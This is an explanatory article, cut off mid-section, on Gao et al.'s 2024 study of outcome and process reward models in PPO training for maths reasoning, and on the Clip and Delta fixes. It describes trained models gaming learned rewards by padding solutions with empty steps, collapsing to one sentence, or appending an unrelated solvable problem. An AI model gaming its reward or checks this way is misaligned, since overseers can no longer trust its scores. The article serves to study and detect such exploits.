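# Learned reward models in reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning: the findings of Gao et al. (2024)

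## The rewards available when training a model on maths problems

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure gives it a numerical score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When a language model is trained on maths problems, the output is a worked solution. The simplest reward comes from comparing the final answer with a known correct one. A more elaborate option is to train a second model, called a reward model, to judge the solution or its individual steps, and to use those judgements as extra reward.

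In October 2024, Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and OpenPsi tested whether adding a learned reward improves on training that only checks the answer. A reward model that judged whole solutions brought no improvement. One that scored each step harmed training, because the model being trained learned to increase its reward by writing unnecessary steps.

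### How the training works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe this in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the problem plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. Any token may earn a reward. The model is trained to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the solution.

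Rewards on maths problems usually arrive at the end of the solution or at the end of each reasoning step, which is roughly a sentence or a paragraph, so most tokens receive no reward. A reward that arrives only at the end is sparse, and Pan and colleagues trace the problem of credit assignment to that sparsity. A thirty-line solution, for example, receives a single number, with no indication of which line was responsible for it.

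Gao and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of work. For their smaller models, with 1.5 billion parameters, each batch held 1,024 problems with eight sampled solutions apiece; for the 7-billion-parameter models it held 4,096 problems, again with eight solutions each. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a value model, which predicts the return from any point in a solution. A token's advantage is, roughly, how much better the return looks after that token than the value model predicted before it. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. For each token it maximises the following quantity, given here as in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a technical report on a maths model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

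$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the solution. Once that ratio has moved past $1\pm\varepsilon$ in the profitable direction, moving it further gains nothing, so each update stays small. (This clipping is part of PPO and has nothing to do with the method called Clip that Gao and colleagues later applied to step scores.)

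Many small updates can still move the model far from its starting point, so training also subtracts a penalty at every token. The penalty is proportional to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability under the current model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Averaged over the model's own solutions, this log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *DeepSeekMath* describes the KL penalty as the standard guard against over-optimising a reward model. The penalty can also matter for stability. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) found that they needed a KL weight of 0.05 to stop their models collapsing after a hundred or so updates.

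### Success reward, outcome reward model, process reward model

The success reward is given once, at the end of a solution, if the final answer matches the known correct answer. A short program can do the comparison, and plausible writing doesn't affect the result. However, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning receives the same reward as a sound one.

An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to estimate how likely a solution is to end in a correct answer. In PPO, its score is normally given once, at the end of the solution, like the success reward. Unlike the success reward, the score is graded, so two wrong solutions can get different scores. It is doubtful that this helps much, because the correct answer is known during training and the program can check directly what the ORM estimates.

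A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step, here between 0 and 1, given the problem and everything written up to the end of that step. This directly addresses the sparsity of rewards, since the model being trained gets feedback throughout the solution. But *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a PRM is itself a learned verifier, so the model can game its step scores, a problem that rule-based checking had removed for final answers.

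Gao and colleagues combined a learned reward with the success reward. Their training objective has this form:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Correct}(q,s)+\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} r\big(q,p^{(k)}\big)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(s\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid q)}\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the problem and $s$ is a $K$-step solution sampled from the model. $\mathrm{Correct}(q,s)$ is the success reward. The prefix $p^{(k)}$ is the solution up to the end of step $k$, and its learned reward is $r$, which the paper calls a dense reward. With an outcome reward model (ORM), the sum reduces to a single score for the finished solution. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights on the learned reward and the KL penalty.

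In the training runs, the success reward had a weight of 5, the process reward a weight of 1, and the KL penalty a weight of 0.1. A correct answer therefore added as much reward as five steps with perfect scores, and the sum does not limit the number of steps.

### How the two reward models were built

Gao and colleagues took their training problems from MathInstruct, a public collection, using only the questions and final answers. They sampled 16 answers to each question from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model from Alibaba. They kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers, presumably because a classifier learns little about the difference between the two from questions the model always or never gets right.

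Labelling solutions for the ORM was then trivial, because a solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct. The researchers trained the ORM on these labels with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier.

Steps are harder, because nobody has an answer key for the middle of a solution. Earlier projects had paid people to mark each step, which is slow and expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way round this by defining the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". Their procedure cuts a solution off after some step, has a language model (the completer) finish it several times, and counts how often the finished versions reach the right answer. The count can become a label in two ways, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes, for $N$ continuations with final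 answers $a_j$ and correct answer $a^*$, essentially as

$$y_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j=a^*),\qquad y_{\text{hard}}=\max_{j}\ \mathbb{1}(a_j=a^*).$$

A step's soft label is the share of continuations from it that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does. Gao and colleagues used the hard label and generated eight continuations from each step with Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

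This standard is generous. If the completer has only a 10% chance of recovering from a given point, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is $1-0.9^8$, or about 57%, so the step is more likely than not to count as correct. At a 25% chance of recovery, the figure is 90%. Wang and colleagues found this problem when they marked 160 steps by hand from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations per step, but accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attributed to false positives.

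A more serious limitation than this noise is that even an accurate label measures only whether the problem can still be solved after a step, not whether the step helped. A step that restates the previous one leaves the problem exactly as solvable as before, so if the previous step has a positive label, the restatement will nearly always have one too.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas a model that predicts future success is a value model. On this view, training on labels made from continuations produces a value model, even if it is called a PRM. Their results reflect the difference. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, a PRM trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples scored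 56.5, while one trained on 860,000 samples labelled by continuation scored 40.1. (The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.) When the task was to pick the best of eight solutions, the PRM with continuation labels did slightly better, at 65.9% against 64.9%, which is about what one would expect of labels derived from final answers.

Human labels might not have fixed the problem with restatements, though, because a true restatement is a correct step, and an annotator asked only about correctness should pass it. Later work has mostly tried to obtain step rewards with fewer resources or make them more accurate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one such method, PRIME, which needs no separate step labels. It derives step rewards from final-answer labels and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's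 latest solutions.

### Why learned rewards looked promising by 2024

Most of the early enthusiasm for reward models came from a different use, in which a language model writes many solutions to the same problem and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used reward models to select among 500 solutions, and those trained on step-level supervision selected better than those trained on outcomes, whatever the amount of training data. Wang and colleagues got similar results with automatic labels. They used a 70-billion-parameter model to generate 256 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Majority voting got 39.4% of the problems right, selection by an ORM 40.4% and selection by their PRM 44.5%.

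A reward model that can pick out good solutions is not necessarily good for training. In selection, it ranks solutions that were not optimised to score well with it. During training, the policy shifts towards whatever scores well. Pan and colleagues point out that this moves the policy increasingly far from the text on which the reward model was trained, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *VeriGate* (2026) acknowledges that PRMs have improved credit assignment but considers them a problematic choice of main reward, partly for this reason.

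There was also direct evidence from training. Wang and colleagues used PPO to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, and measured its accuracy when it always takes the likeliest next token (greedy accuracy). Using an ORM as the reward raised accuracy from 77.9% to 81.8% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 31.3% on MATH. Using their PRM raised it to 84.1% and 33.0%. These are solid gains, and the PRM's lead suggests that step scores carried more usable information than the ORM's single score. However, the comparison did not include a PPO run on the success reward alone. The only other baseline was fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions, which is a different algorithm, so the results don't establish that a learned reward is better than checking the final answer.

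*DeepSeekMath* also leaves the benefit of a learned reward model unclear. It introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that drops the value model and compares each solution with others to the same problem. Training with a learned reward model raised its 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. In a smaller experiment, step-level rewards beat outcome-level ones, and GRPO beat a method that checked answers by rule and trained only on the correct solutions. But GRPO also penalised wrong solutions, which the other method did not, so the reward model may account for little of GRPO's advantage.

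The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba, took a more guarded approach. Its reward model scored whole solutions, having learned from final-answer labels to rank correct ones above incorrect ones. The training reward combined this score $r_m$ with a rule-based check $r_v$, equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

$$r=\sigma(0.5\,r_m)+(r_v-1)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a correct solution always scores above 0 and an incorrect one always scores below 0. The reward model can change the order of solutions within each group, but it cannot rank an incorrect solution above a correct one.

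Havrilla and colleagues had already run the comparison missing from the more hopeful papers, using PPO on GSM8K with Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. When the models had first been fine-tuned on worked solutions, adding an ORM raised the smaller model's greedy accuracy from 44% to 46% and left the larger model's at 51%. Without that fine-tuning, the ORM sped up early learning but lowered final accuracy, from 32% to 29% for the smaller model and from 41% to 38% for the larger. Gao and colleagues cite this work as a case of performance degrading with a reward model alone. That description is harsher than the figures, which show a loss of three points without the fine-tuning and a small gain or no change with it.

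## Adding a learned reward and recognising when it is exploited

Havrilla and colleagues' comparison covered only an ORM. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested both an ORM and a PRM in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They started from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and also built both reward models on it. They then added each learned reward to the success reward, trained for five epochs (passes through the training problems) and measured accuracy on the MATH test set. The table gives greedy accuracy and sampling accuracy, which is measured with the model drawing each token at random according to its probabilities (temperature 1).

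| Reward during training | Epoch | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampling accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward | 5 | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success reward + ORM | 5 | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Success reward + PRM | 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success reward + normalised PRM | 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Success reward + normalised PRM | 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |

The epochs differ because accuracy in the PRM runs fell during training, and the researchers reported early results for those runs. The 11.16% therefore makes the plain PRM look better than it would have later in training.

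### The outcome reward model changed nothing

Adding the ORM changed greedy accuracy by 0.01 points and sampling accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Solution length and the number of steps changed much as they did under the success reward alone, so there is no sign that the model was exploiting the ORM. The paper does not report the spread across repeated runs, so a benefit or harm of a few tenths of a point could have gone unnoticed.

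Gao and colleagues suggest that the ORM added nothing to the answer check. They did not test this hypothesis separately, but it is plausible because the ORM repeats the success reward when it scores a solution correctly and adds noise when it doesn't.

An ORM would probably help most on problems where all eight sampled solutions fail, because only its graded scores could then distinguish them. Any such benefit was too small to show up here. A 1.5-billion-parameter ORM may be poor at scoring solutions to problems that a model of its own size can't solve.

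### The process reward model made things much worse

With the PRM, greedy accuracy after one epoch was less than half its level before any training, even though the success reward was still in place.

Greedy accuracy also dropped below sampling accuracy, which is unusual. The starting model was far more accurate when it took its most likely token each time than when it sampled. This reversal would make sense if the most likely continuation of a solution had become another useless step, which random sampling sometimes avoids.

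The researchers also tried normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done. Normalisation usually means subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, so that only steps with above-average scores earn a positive reward. At epoch 2, sampling accuracy matched the success reward's final figure, but it fell sharply from the third epoch. Anyone who had stopped after two epochs could easily have concluded that normalisation worked. Normalisation probably delayed the fall, rather than preventing it, because it removes the automatic reward for every step but still rewards a useless step that scores above the average.

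Gao and colleagues attribute both failures to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without getting better at the task it stands for. Their PRM run shows how this happened. The training program rewards each step, and it identifies steps by the format of the text, such as line breaks or a marker that the model writes. The model being trained therefore controls how many rewards it collects.

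One solution that exploits the PRM answers a question about the tenth term of the sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its first five steps read "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". As printed, these steps are only headings, with no formula or solution, yet the PRM scored them 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. Much later steps include "Step ready" (0.12), "Step nothing" (0.13) and an emoji (0.20).

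The return for the whole solution was 146.42. A step earns at most 1 and a correct answer earns 5, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps. The number was probably much higher, because the late steps earned so little. If the steps after the first five averaged 0.5, there were roughly 280 of them.

The high scores at the start come from a fault in the PRM, which rates harmless statements as good. This fault results from how its training steps were labelled, since writing "Establish formula" does not stop anyone from solving the problem.

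The late steps have a different cause. The PRM gives "Step nothing" a score of 0.13, which is fairly sensible for a poor step. But the return is the sum of all the scores, so writing another step with a small positive score earns more than stopping. Thirty-four steps at 0.15 each earn more than a correct answer. Steps like these, which add nothing to the solution but still receive a score, are padding steps.

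A more accurate PRM would therefore only partly solve the problem. It would give the empty headings lower scores, but as long as padding scored above zero, a long enough solution could still have a large return. Gao and colleagues confirmed this diagnosis by scoring solutions they had padded themselves.

The KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, is too small to prevent this. A step's reward of 0.13 exceeds its penalty as long as the log ratios of its tokens sum to less than 1.3, so the trained model can be up to 3.7 times as likely as the starting model to write that step. Repetition probably makes the penalty even smaller, because after a few dozen near-identical lines, even the starting model would assign a high probability to another one.

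### Signs to watch during training

Step count and solution length are the easiest measures to record, and both rose markedly in the PRM run. Neither is conclusive, because a longer solution may just be more careful, so it helps to check the average step length as well. In the exploited solutions, steps got shorter as their number grew, until the model was writing a single word or emoji per step, which would be unlikely in careful working.

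Repetition is also easy to measure. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use a repeat score based on n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or punctuation marks:

$$\text{repeat score}=\max_{n\in\{2,3\}}\left(1-\frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}\right)$$

The repeat score runs from 0 to 1. The phrase "the answer is", written ten times in a row, contains 29 two-word runs, of which only three are distinct, so it scores about 0.90. Ordinary solutions also repeat some phrases, so the starting model's score is the natural baseline. The measure misses padding that uses new words each time, which scores low.

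The strongest evidence of exploitation is a learned reward that rises while accuracy falls. Detecting this requires recording the success reward and the learned reward separately. In the objective Gao and colleagues used, a solution could lose the 5 points for a correct answer and still gain overall by adding padding, so a chart of the total reward would have shown steady improvement. Researchers should also track accuracy on problems outside the training set.

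Reading a few of the highest-scoring solutions is also worthwhile, because a problem like "Step nothing" is obvious without statistics.

### Other reward models, other exploits

Other PRMs have produced the same result. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at ShanghaiTech University, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using learned rewards alone, with no check of the final answer. They tried a conventional PRM and PQM, which is trained to rank the steps of a solution. In both cases the reward climbed quickly, accuracy fell, solutions became very long and the repeat score came close to its maximum. One solution about an arithmetic sequence starts sensibly, contains a mistake, starts over and eventually repeats "Let9" over and over. Another moves from a counting problem to repeated questions about the values of a function that isn't in the problem.

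Exploitation can also make solutions shorter. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on PRM scores alone, using problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. With a PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had stopped attempting the problems and output only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

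The difference comes from how the researchers combined the step scores. Gao and colleagues added them up, which rewards writing more steps. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest score in the solution. Under that rule, an extra step can never raise the reward and may lower it, so the safest solution is a single step with nothing in it that could be wrong.

Gao et al.'s second process reward model (PRM), from the Skywork project, scored a solution by its last step. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. When the trained model's solutions to new problems were reworded without changing the mathematics, their average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's solutions averaged 0.246, so the researchers conclude that 43% of the gain in reward from training came from style.

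So few answers were right that the other 57% should not be treated as better reasoning. But AIME problems are so hard for a model of this size that low accuracy alone is weak evidence of what the PRM did to it. The collapse into one empty sentence is much clearer evidence of the PRM's effect.

Two further rules appear in Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, who also trained without checking the true answer. Their reward model judges each step correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps judged correct:

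$$r=0.4\cdot\frac{k}{n}+0.6\cdot y$$

Here $k$ of the solution's $n$ steps are judged correct, and $y$ is 1 if the overall verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. This reward cannot exceed 1 however long the solution becomes, yet the model still learned to pad its solutions. If three of ten steps are wrong, adding ten trivial but correct steps raises the share of correct steps from 70% to 85%, and the reward by 0.06.

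The paper shows two solutions to the same problem from this run. Both reach the answer 70, but the earlier one takes 19 steps and the later one takes 39, with simple conversions spread over several lines. This exploitation is milder than a collapse and harder to notice, although this version had the worst accuracy of the four ways of using the scores that the researchers compared.

Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The model learned to put its entire solution in a single step, which earned the full reward. An alarm set only for rising step counts would not have detected this, because the count fell to one.

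The evidence is mixed on whether positive scores cause padding and negative scores cause shortening. In one case that fits this pattern, Zhang and colleagues took the logarithm of their PRM's and PQM's scores. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so each extra step lowered the total reward, and solutions became shorter.

However, their own reward model, CRM, also uses a logarithm. It estimates $h$, the probability that a step is wrong given that all earlier steps were correct, and gives the step a reward of $\log(1-h)$. Training with CRM was stable, and accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, reached 77.8%, compared with 76.2% with the success reward alone. When the researchers replaced the logarithm with $1-h$, which is never negative, solutions became shorter instead of longer. The sign of the scores is therefore not the whole explanation, and it seems wise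 to watch for sudden changes in length in either direction.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), lists adding needless steps and using extremely few steps among the known exploits. It also cites PAPO, a method for combining outcome and process rewards, whose developers found that training on PRM scores alone led to reward hacking and collapse.

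### When an outcome reward model is exploited

The ORM in the first experiment had none of these problems, but ORMs are not safe in general. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an ORM's verdict as the only reward. The ORM answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. They ran the same test with two PRMs that judge the steps before giving a verdict, one of which also explains each judgement.

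All three failed in the same way. In one problem, the task was to find how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer was 204. The model answered 2.5, which is a walking speed, then added an unrelated problem, multiplying a small matrix by $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, and received a reward of 1.0. It had learned to append a problem it could already solve, and the reward models scored that problem instead of the original. Accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

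The runs with PRMs reached full reward within 50 to 100 updates, whereas the run with the ORM progressed smoothly until about update 400 and then suddenly collapsed. A few hundred smooth updates are therefore weak evidence that training with an ORM will remain stable.

The researchers stopped this exploit by giving a solution no reward unless it contained exactly one marked answer and no text after it. With this rule in place, the ORM raised average accuracy on three test sets from 29.7% to 33.5%, compared with 38% for training on the success reward. The PRM that explained its judgements did better than either, at 41.1%. This result favours learned rewards, though two of the three test sets are AIME papers of only 30 problems each.

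This kind of failure can also occur without a learned reward model. Rahman and colleagues also tried treating the most common answer among 16 solutions as correct. Accuracy tracked the success reward at first, then collapsed after 150 updates because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Solution length need not change in such a case.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, kept the success reward and gave the ORM's score only once per solution. If that score had the same weight as their process reward, a wrong answer earned at most 1 and a correct answer at least 5, so raising the ORM's score at the expense of a correct answer would have reduced the total reward.

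The answer check alone does not explain the difference, because it was also present when the model exploited the PRM. In that case, the step scores could add up to far more than 5. An ORM seems exploitable when its score is the whole reward, or when its weight is large enough for a high score to outweigh a wrong answer.

This conclusion comes from comparing separate papers, which used different models, algorithms and kinds of ORM. None of them tested the same ORM both with and without the answer check. Even when the ORM's score has a small weight, the model could still exploit it. On problems the model never solves, that score is the only positive reward available, so the model loses no reward for correct answers by using a trick that raises it.

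## Bounding the process reward with Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two methods, Clip and Delta, to stop the model from earning more reward by padding. Both leave the PRM unchanged and alter how its scores turn into rewards, and they work separately or together.

### Clip

Let $v_k$ be the PRM's score for step $k$, and let $r_k$ be the reward that the step earns. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from the score and caps the result at zero:

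$$r_k=\min(v_k-\eta,\;0)$$

Clip gives a step zero reward if it scores above the threshold, and a penalty equal to the shortfall if it scores below. Since no step can receive a positive reward, adding steps never raises the total process reward.

The five empty headings at the start of the exploited solution scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. These scores add up to 4.78, almost as much as the reward for a correct answer. Clip with an illustrative threshold of 0.9 reduces the reward for each heading to 0. The emoji step later in the same solution scored 0.20, so its reward drops to -0.70.

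Clip's subtraction matters as much as its cap, because a cap alone would not solve the problem. If every score above 0.9 became 0.9, each heading would still earn 0.9, and ten headings would earn twice as much as five. Pan and colleagues summarise Clip as capping the process reward at a threshold, which leaves out the subtraction.

The paper does not give the threshold used in training. It states only that with a suitable one, most steps receive 0 and low-scoring steps receive a negative reward. In the exploited solution, a threshold of 0.15 would be far too low, because the emoji would receive no penalty and "Step ready", which scored 0.12, would receive a penalty of just 0.03. At 0.97, three of the five headings would be penalized, but so would many steps in sound solutions, which would give the model a reason to write fewer steps. A sensible way to choose the threshold is probably to score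 correct solutions from the starting model and set it below most of their step scores. This needs repeating for each new PRM, because two PRMs can score the same step quite differently.

Clip can penalize sound steps on hard problems. Suppose the PRM's scores match its labels, which marked a step correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeded. On a problem where each continuation has a 5% chance of success, a sound step would score about 0.34 and lose 0.56. Ten such steps would lose 5.6, more than the 5 points for a correct answer. This case is extreme, since scores should rise as a correct solution nears its end. But Clip sets an upper limit on the total process reward and no lower limit, so a long, careful attempt at a hard problem can be penalized more than a quick guess.

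### Delta

Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. In a solution of $K$ steps:

$$r_k=\begin{cases}v_k-v_{k+1} & \text{if } k<K-1\\ v_{K-1} & \text{if } k=K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k=K\end{cases}$$

The last step gets no process reward because Gao and colleagues consider the success reward enough guidance there. For the five headings, the rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0. They add up to 0.98, the first heading's score, and adding more steps after the first would not change this total.

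Pan and colleagues describe Delta as bounding the change in reward between adjacent steps, but the formula uses the change in score as the reward and puts no limit on it. The individual rewards can look perverse, because a step can be penalized when the next one scores higher. For example, a step that scores 0.3 earns −0.6 if the next step scores 0.9 and is not the last.

The rewards make more sense once they are added up, because PPO judges a step by its return. The paper's theorem gives that return. With $\alpha$ again the weight on the process reward, and $C$ the success reward, the return for any step before the last is

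$$G_k=\alpha\big[(v_k-v_{k+1})+(v_{k+1}-v_{k+2})+\dots+(v_{K-2}-v_{K-1})+v_{K-1}\big]+C=\alpha v_k+C.$$

Every score after $v_k$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. For the last step, the return is just $C$. Since no score exceeds 1, the process reward can add at most $\alpha$ to the return from any point, however long the solution is.

With the raw scores, the first heading in the exploited solution had a return of 146.42, nearly all of it from the padding that followed. Under Delta, its return is 0.98 plus any success reward. Later scores cancel fully only if training doesn't discount later rewards. With a per-step discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, a fraction of each later score is subtracted from the return, starting with $1-\gamma$ of the next step's score, so good later steps would count slightly against earlier ones.

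### Applying Clip first and Delta second

The combined method, PR-Clip-Delta, applies Delta to the clipped scores. Suppose the third of the five scores is 0.20 instead of 0.96. The table shows the process part of the return from each step, with the threshold still at 0.9 and the weight at 1.

| Step | Score | Raw scores | Clip | Delta | PR-Clip-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 4.02 | −0.70 | 0.98 | 0 |
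| 2 | 0.97 | 3.04 | −0.70 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2.07 | −0.70 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.87 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Clip alone, the third step's penalty also lowers the returns of the first two steps, because a step's return includes the rewards that come after it. This is sometimes warranted, since a bad second step can cause a bad third one. Often, though, the earlier steps did not cause the mistake, and training has to average out the error over many solutions.

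PR-Clip-Delta puts the whole penalty on the third step. The clipped scores are 0, 0, −0.70, 0 and 0, and taking differences gives rewards of 0, 0.70, −0.70, 0 and 0. The second step receives 0.70 because the step after it is bad, but the third step's −0.70 cancels this, so the second step's return is 0.

The order matters because applying Delta first would turn a run of good scores into differences close to zero. Clip would then subtract nearly 0.9 from most of them, penalizing almost every step, however good it was.

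### How Delta differs from potential-based shaping

Taking differences between scores is an old idea in reinforcement learning. Researchers often add extra rewards to guide a learner, a practice called reward shaping, but this can lead to reward hacking. In his lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an agent that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal but instead rode in circles to collect reward, much as a model can pad its solution with extra steps.

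Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which extra rewards are safe. The designer assigns each state a value, called its potential, and rewards each move with the change in potential. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes this reward as

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the potential, $s$ the current state and $s'$ the next. Going round in a circle brings no net gain, and the best policy for the original task remains the best policy with the extra reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of change may make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the task.

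Delta resembles potential-based shaping but has the opposite sign, because it subtracts the next step's score from the current one. Suppose the potential after each step is its PRM score, the potential is 0 before the first step and after the last, and there is no discounting. Potential-based shaping then gives the five headings rewards of 0.98, −0.01, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.94, which add up to 0.

The shaping part of the return from step $k$ is $-v_{k-1}$, the negative of the previous step's score. That score is already fixed when the model writes step $k$, so it cannot make one version of the step better than another. Under Delta, the process part of the return is $v_k$, which depends on what the model writes at step $k$, so Delta can change which solution is best and the guarantee does not cover it.

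This is not necessarily a disadvantage. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, so any benefit has to come from faster learning. Wiewiora proved that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of each action's value. For the PRM to change how the model reasons, its reward must be able to alter the model's preferences, which means a bad PRM will alter them for the worse.

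Zhang and colleagues used the standard sign to derive CRM's step reward, $\log(1-h)$, as a change in the potential $\log S(t)$, where $S(t)$ is the estimated probability that the reasoning has not gone wrong by step $t$. However, they did not set the potential of a finished solution to zero, and they trained without an answer check. The rewards therefore add up to $\log S(T)$, the log of the reward model's estimated probability that the whole $T$-step solution is right. The 1999 guarantee does not protect against errors in that estimate.

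### What the update encourages

With PR-Clip-Delta, the process rewards in the table add up to 0, as they would if the third step had kept its score of 0.96. The bad step therefore does not change the total, but training still discourages it. Gao and colleagues do not give the explanation below, which is derived from the paper's formulas. It ignores the KL penalty and PPO's limit on the size of each update.

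To increase a total reward, a policy-gradient method multiplies the direction that makes each step more likely by the rewards that the step can influence. Usually those are the rewards from that step onwards, because earlier rewards are already settled. Under Delta they are not, because the reward for step $k-1$ contains $-v_k$, which depends on step $k$. Including that earlier reward gives step $k$ a process credit of

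$$(v_{k-1}-v_k)+v_k=v_{k-1}.$$

The bounded total equals the first step's score, which is fixed before the model writes any later step. This score therefore does not, on average, push later steps in any direction, so the true gradient of the total gives no process feedback to any step after the first.

PPO counts only the rewards from step $k$ onwards. It leaves out the $-v_k$ in the previous reward and credits the step with $v_k$. The paper's own formula for the update shows the result:

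$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla\log\pi\big(s^{(k)}\mid q,p^{(k-1)}\big)\,\big(\alpha v_k+C\big)$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ is step $k$. (As printed, the formula also credits the last step with its score, although the theorem gives that step only the success reward.)

Suppose, for example, that every solution has three steps and a correct answer. The first step always scores 0.9, and the second scores 0.9 with probability $p$ and 0.2 otherwise. Delta's rewards are 0, 0.9 and 0 when the second step is good, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0 when it is poor. Both sets add up to 0.9, so the total's gradient with respect to $p$ is zero. But the return from the second step onward is 0.7 higher when that step is good. If $p$ is a logistic function of one parameter, the expected update to that parameter is $0.7\,p(1-p)$, or 0.175 at $p=0.5$, so training raises $p$ even though the total stays at 0.9.

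Delta could work partly because it bounds the total reward, which Gao et al. present as the key idea. It also turns the PRM into a source of local feedback, since each step before the last is credited according to its own score and the final result.

Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that an update of this kind need not be the gradient of any function. They studied a common shortcut in methods that discount future rewards. With a discount factor of 0, the shortcut credits each action with only its immediate reward, as Delta's process term does. In one of their examples, this update drives the policy towards a total reward of −99, the worst possible, when the opposite choices would have given 99.

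Delta is much less likely to fail that badly. Every step still receives the full success reward, which has five times the weight of the process reward. The PRM's scores also partly reflect what follows a step, because its labels came from continuations. Even so, a rising total reward is a poor measure of progress under Delta, and the usual guarantees for gradient methods don't apply.

### The test on padded solutions

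Gao and colleagues tested the reward formulas on solutions they had padded themselves. Their printed example is a word problem about dividing baseball cards, and its correct answer is 110. They padded the solution in three ways: adding nonsense steps such as "Step done", repeating a middle step, and repeating the final sentence, "The answer is: 110". They then compared each padded solution's return with the original's. A higher return for the padded version means that the formula favours padding.

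They also tested two existing remedies. A length penalty subtracts something from the reward for each step, and length normalisation divides each score by the number of steps:

$$r_k=v_k-k\,c\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_k=\frac{v_k}{K}$$

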